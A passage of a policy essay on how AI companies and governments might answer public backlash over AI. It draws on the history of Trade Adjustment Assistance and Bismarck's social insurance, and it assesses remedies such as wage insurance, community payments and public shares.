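Andrew Hall argues in Free Systems that AI companies can't prevent a backlash by offering the public a deal. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week without a pay cut, and Anthropic has suggested adapting Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, to cover automation. Hall compares such proposals to an offer to settle, made by the side that would cause the harm before any negotiation has started. He points out that Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from more radical politicians. He also expects people who lose their jobs to demand far more than the companies are offering, such as a right for workers to refuse automation.

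In the 1880s, Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance in Germany, partly to draw workers away from socialism. The insurance lasted and other countries copied it, but the Social Democrats' share of the vote still rose from 6% in 1881 to 20% in 1890 and 35% in 1912. Bismarck also banned socialist organisations until 1890, which may have won the party some sympathy. This example suggests that benefits granted by a government can help people for generations without resolving disputes over who should govern.

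The history of TAA fits Hall's theory less well. The head of the steelworkers' union proposed such a programme in 1954, and Kennedy's support for it helped him win union backing. Although workers' own representatives had asked for the programme, by the 1970s unions were calling it "burial insurance" because it paid too little and didn't save jobs.

Hall would rather have companies share data on AI's effects and commit now to sharing profits if unemployment passes a set level. Such a trigger would avoid spending money on job losses that never happen. But officials can't yet measure how much unemployment AI causes, and a national trigger could miss a hiring freeze that mainly affects young people.

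### Are remedies a way to buy off critics?

Remedies might also reduce the political pressure to prevent the harm in the first place. Richardson, in *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the US Trade Act of 1974*, writes that one of TAA's goals was to "bleed political pressure for protectionism". It may have worked, since Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more successful TAA applications made fewer requests for protection from imports. Leibenluft argues that politicians used the programme as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented job losses. McGuire openly states a similar aim for AI, wanting to share the gains partly because an angry public would end the "permissive innovation environment".

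If public opposition makes AI safer, reducing that opposition with payments could make AI more dangerous. This objection is weak against wage insurance, because a worker who receives it can still vote for strict AI laws, and it would be cruel to leave her poor so that she stays angry. It is stronger against a community payment that stops if the council criticises the developer, and against public shares, which would give every voter a financial reason to oppose limits on AI. People who think frontier models are dangerous want testing and enforceable limits, which none of these remedies provides.

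### What could be in place by the end of 2028?

| Remedy | Main complaint | Within two years? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid tariffs | Electricity bills | Yes, some state regulators already use them |
| Community payments | Noise, land use and lost tax revenue | Yes, by contract |
| Citizens' assemblies | Lack of say | Yes, but a binding response is less likely |
| Consent-based siting | Lack of say and local costs | The rules could be, in some states |
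| Wage insurance and retraining | Lost income | Possibly, if Congress revives TAA and widens it |
| Subsidy for junior hiring | No first job | Possibly, with a new tax credit |
| Public shares in AI firms | Concentrated wealth | A fund perhaps, but not a useful income |

The remedies for local costs could come first because they don't need Congress. States could also pay for wage insurance or hiring subsidies themselves. In May 2026, California's governor ordered agencies to study subsidies for firms that keep their workers, according to Post Labor Investing, citing the New York Times. A federal wealth fund would probably take much longer. Trump ordered a plan for one in February 2025, due within 90 days, but more than 16 months later the fund existed only on paper, according to Better Than Random's *Wind of change*. Passing a law wouldn't guarantee quick help either, since Trade Adjustment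 Assistance (TAA) was more than six years old before it helped any workers.
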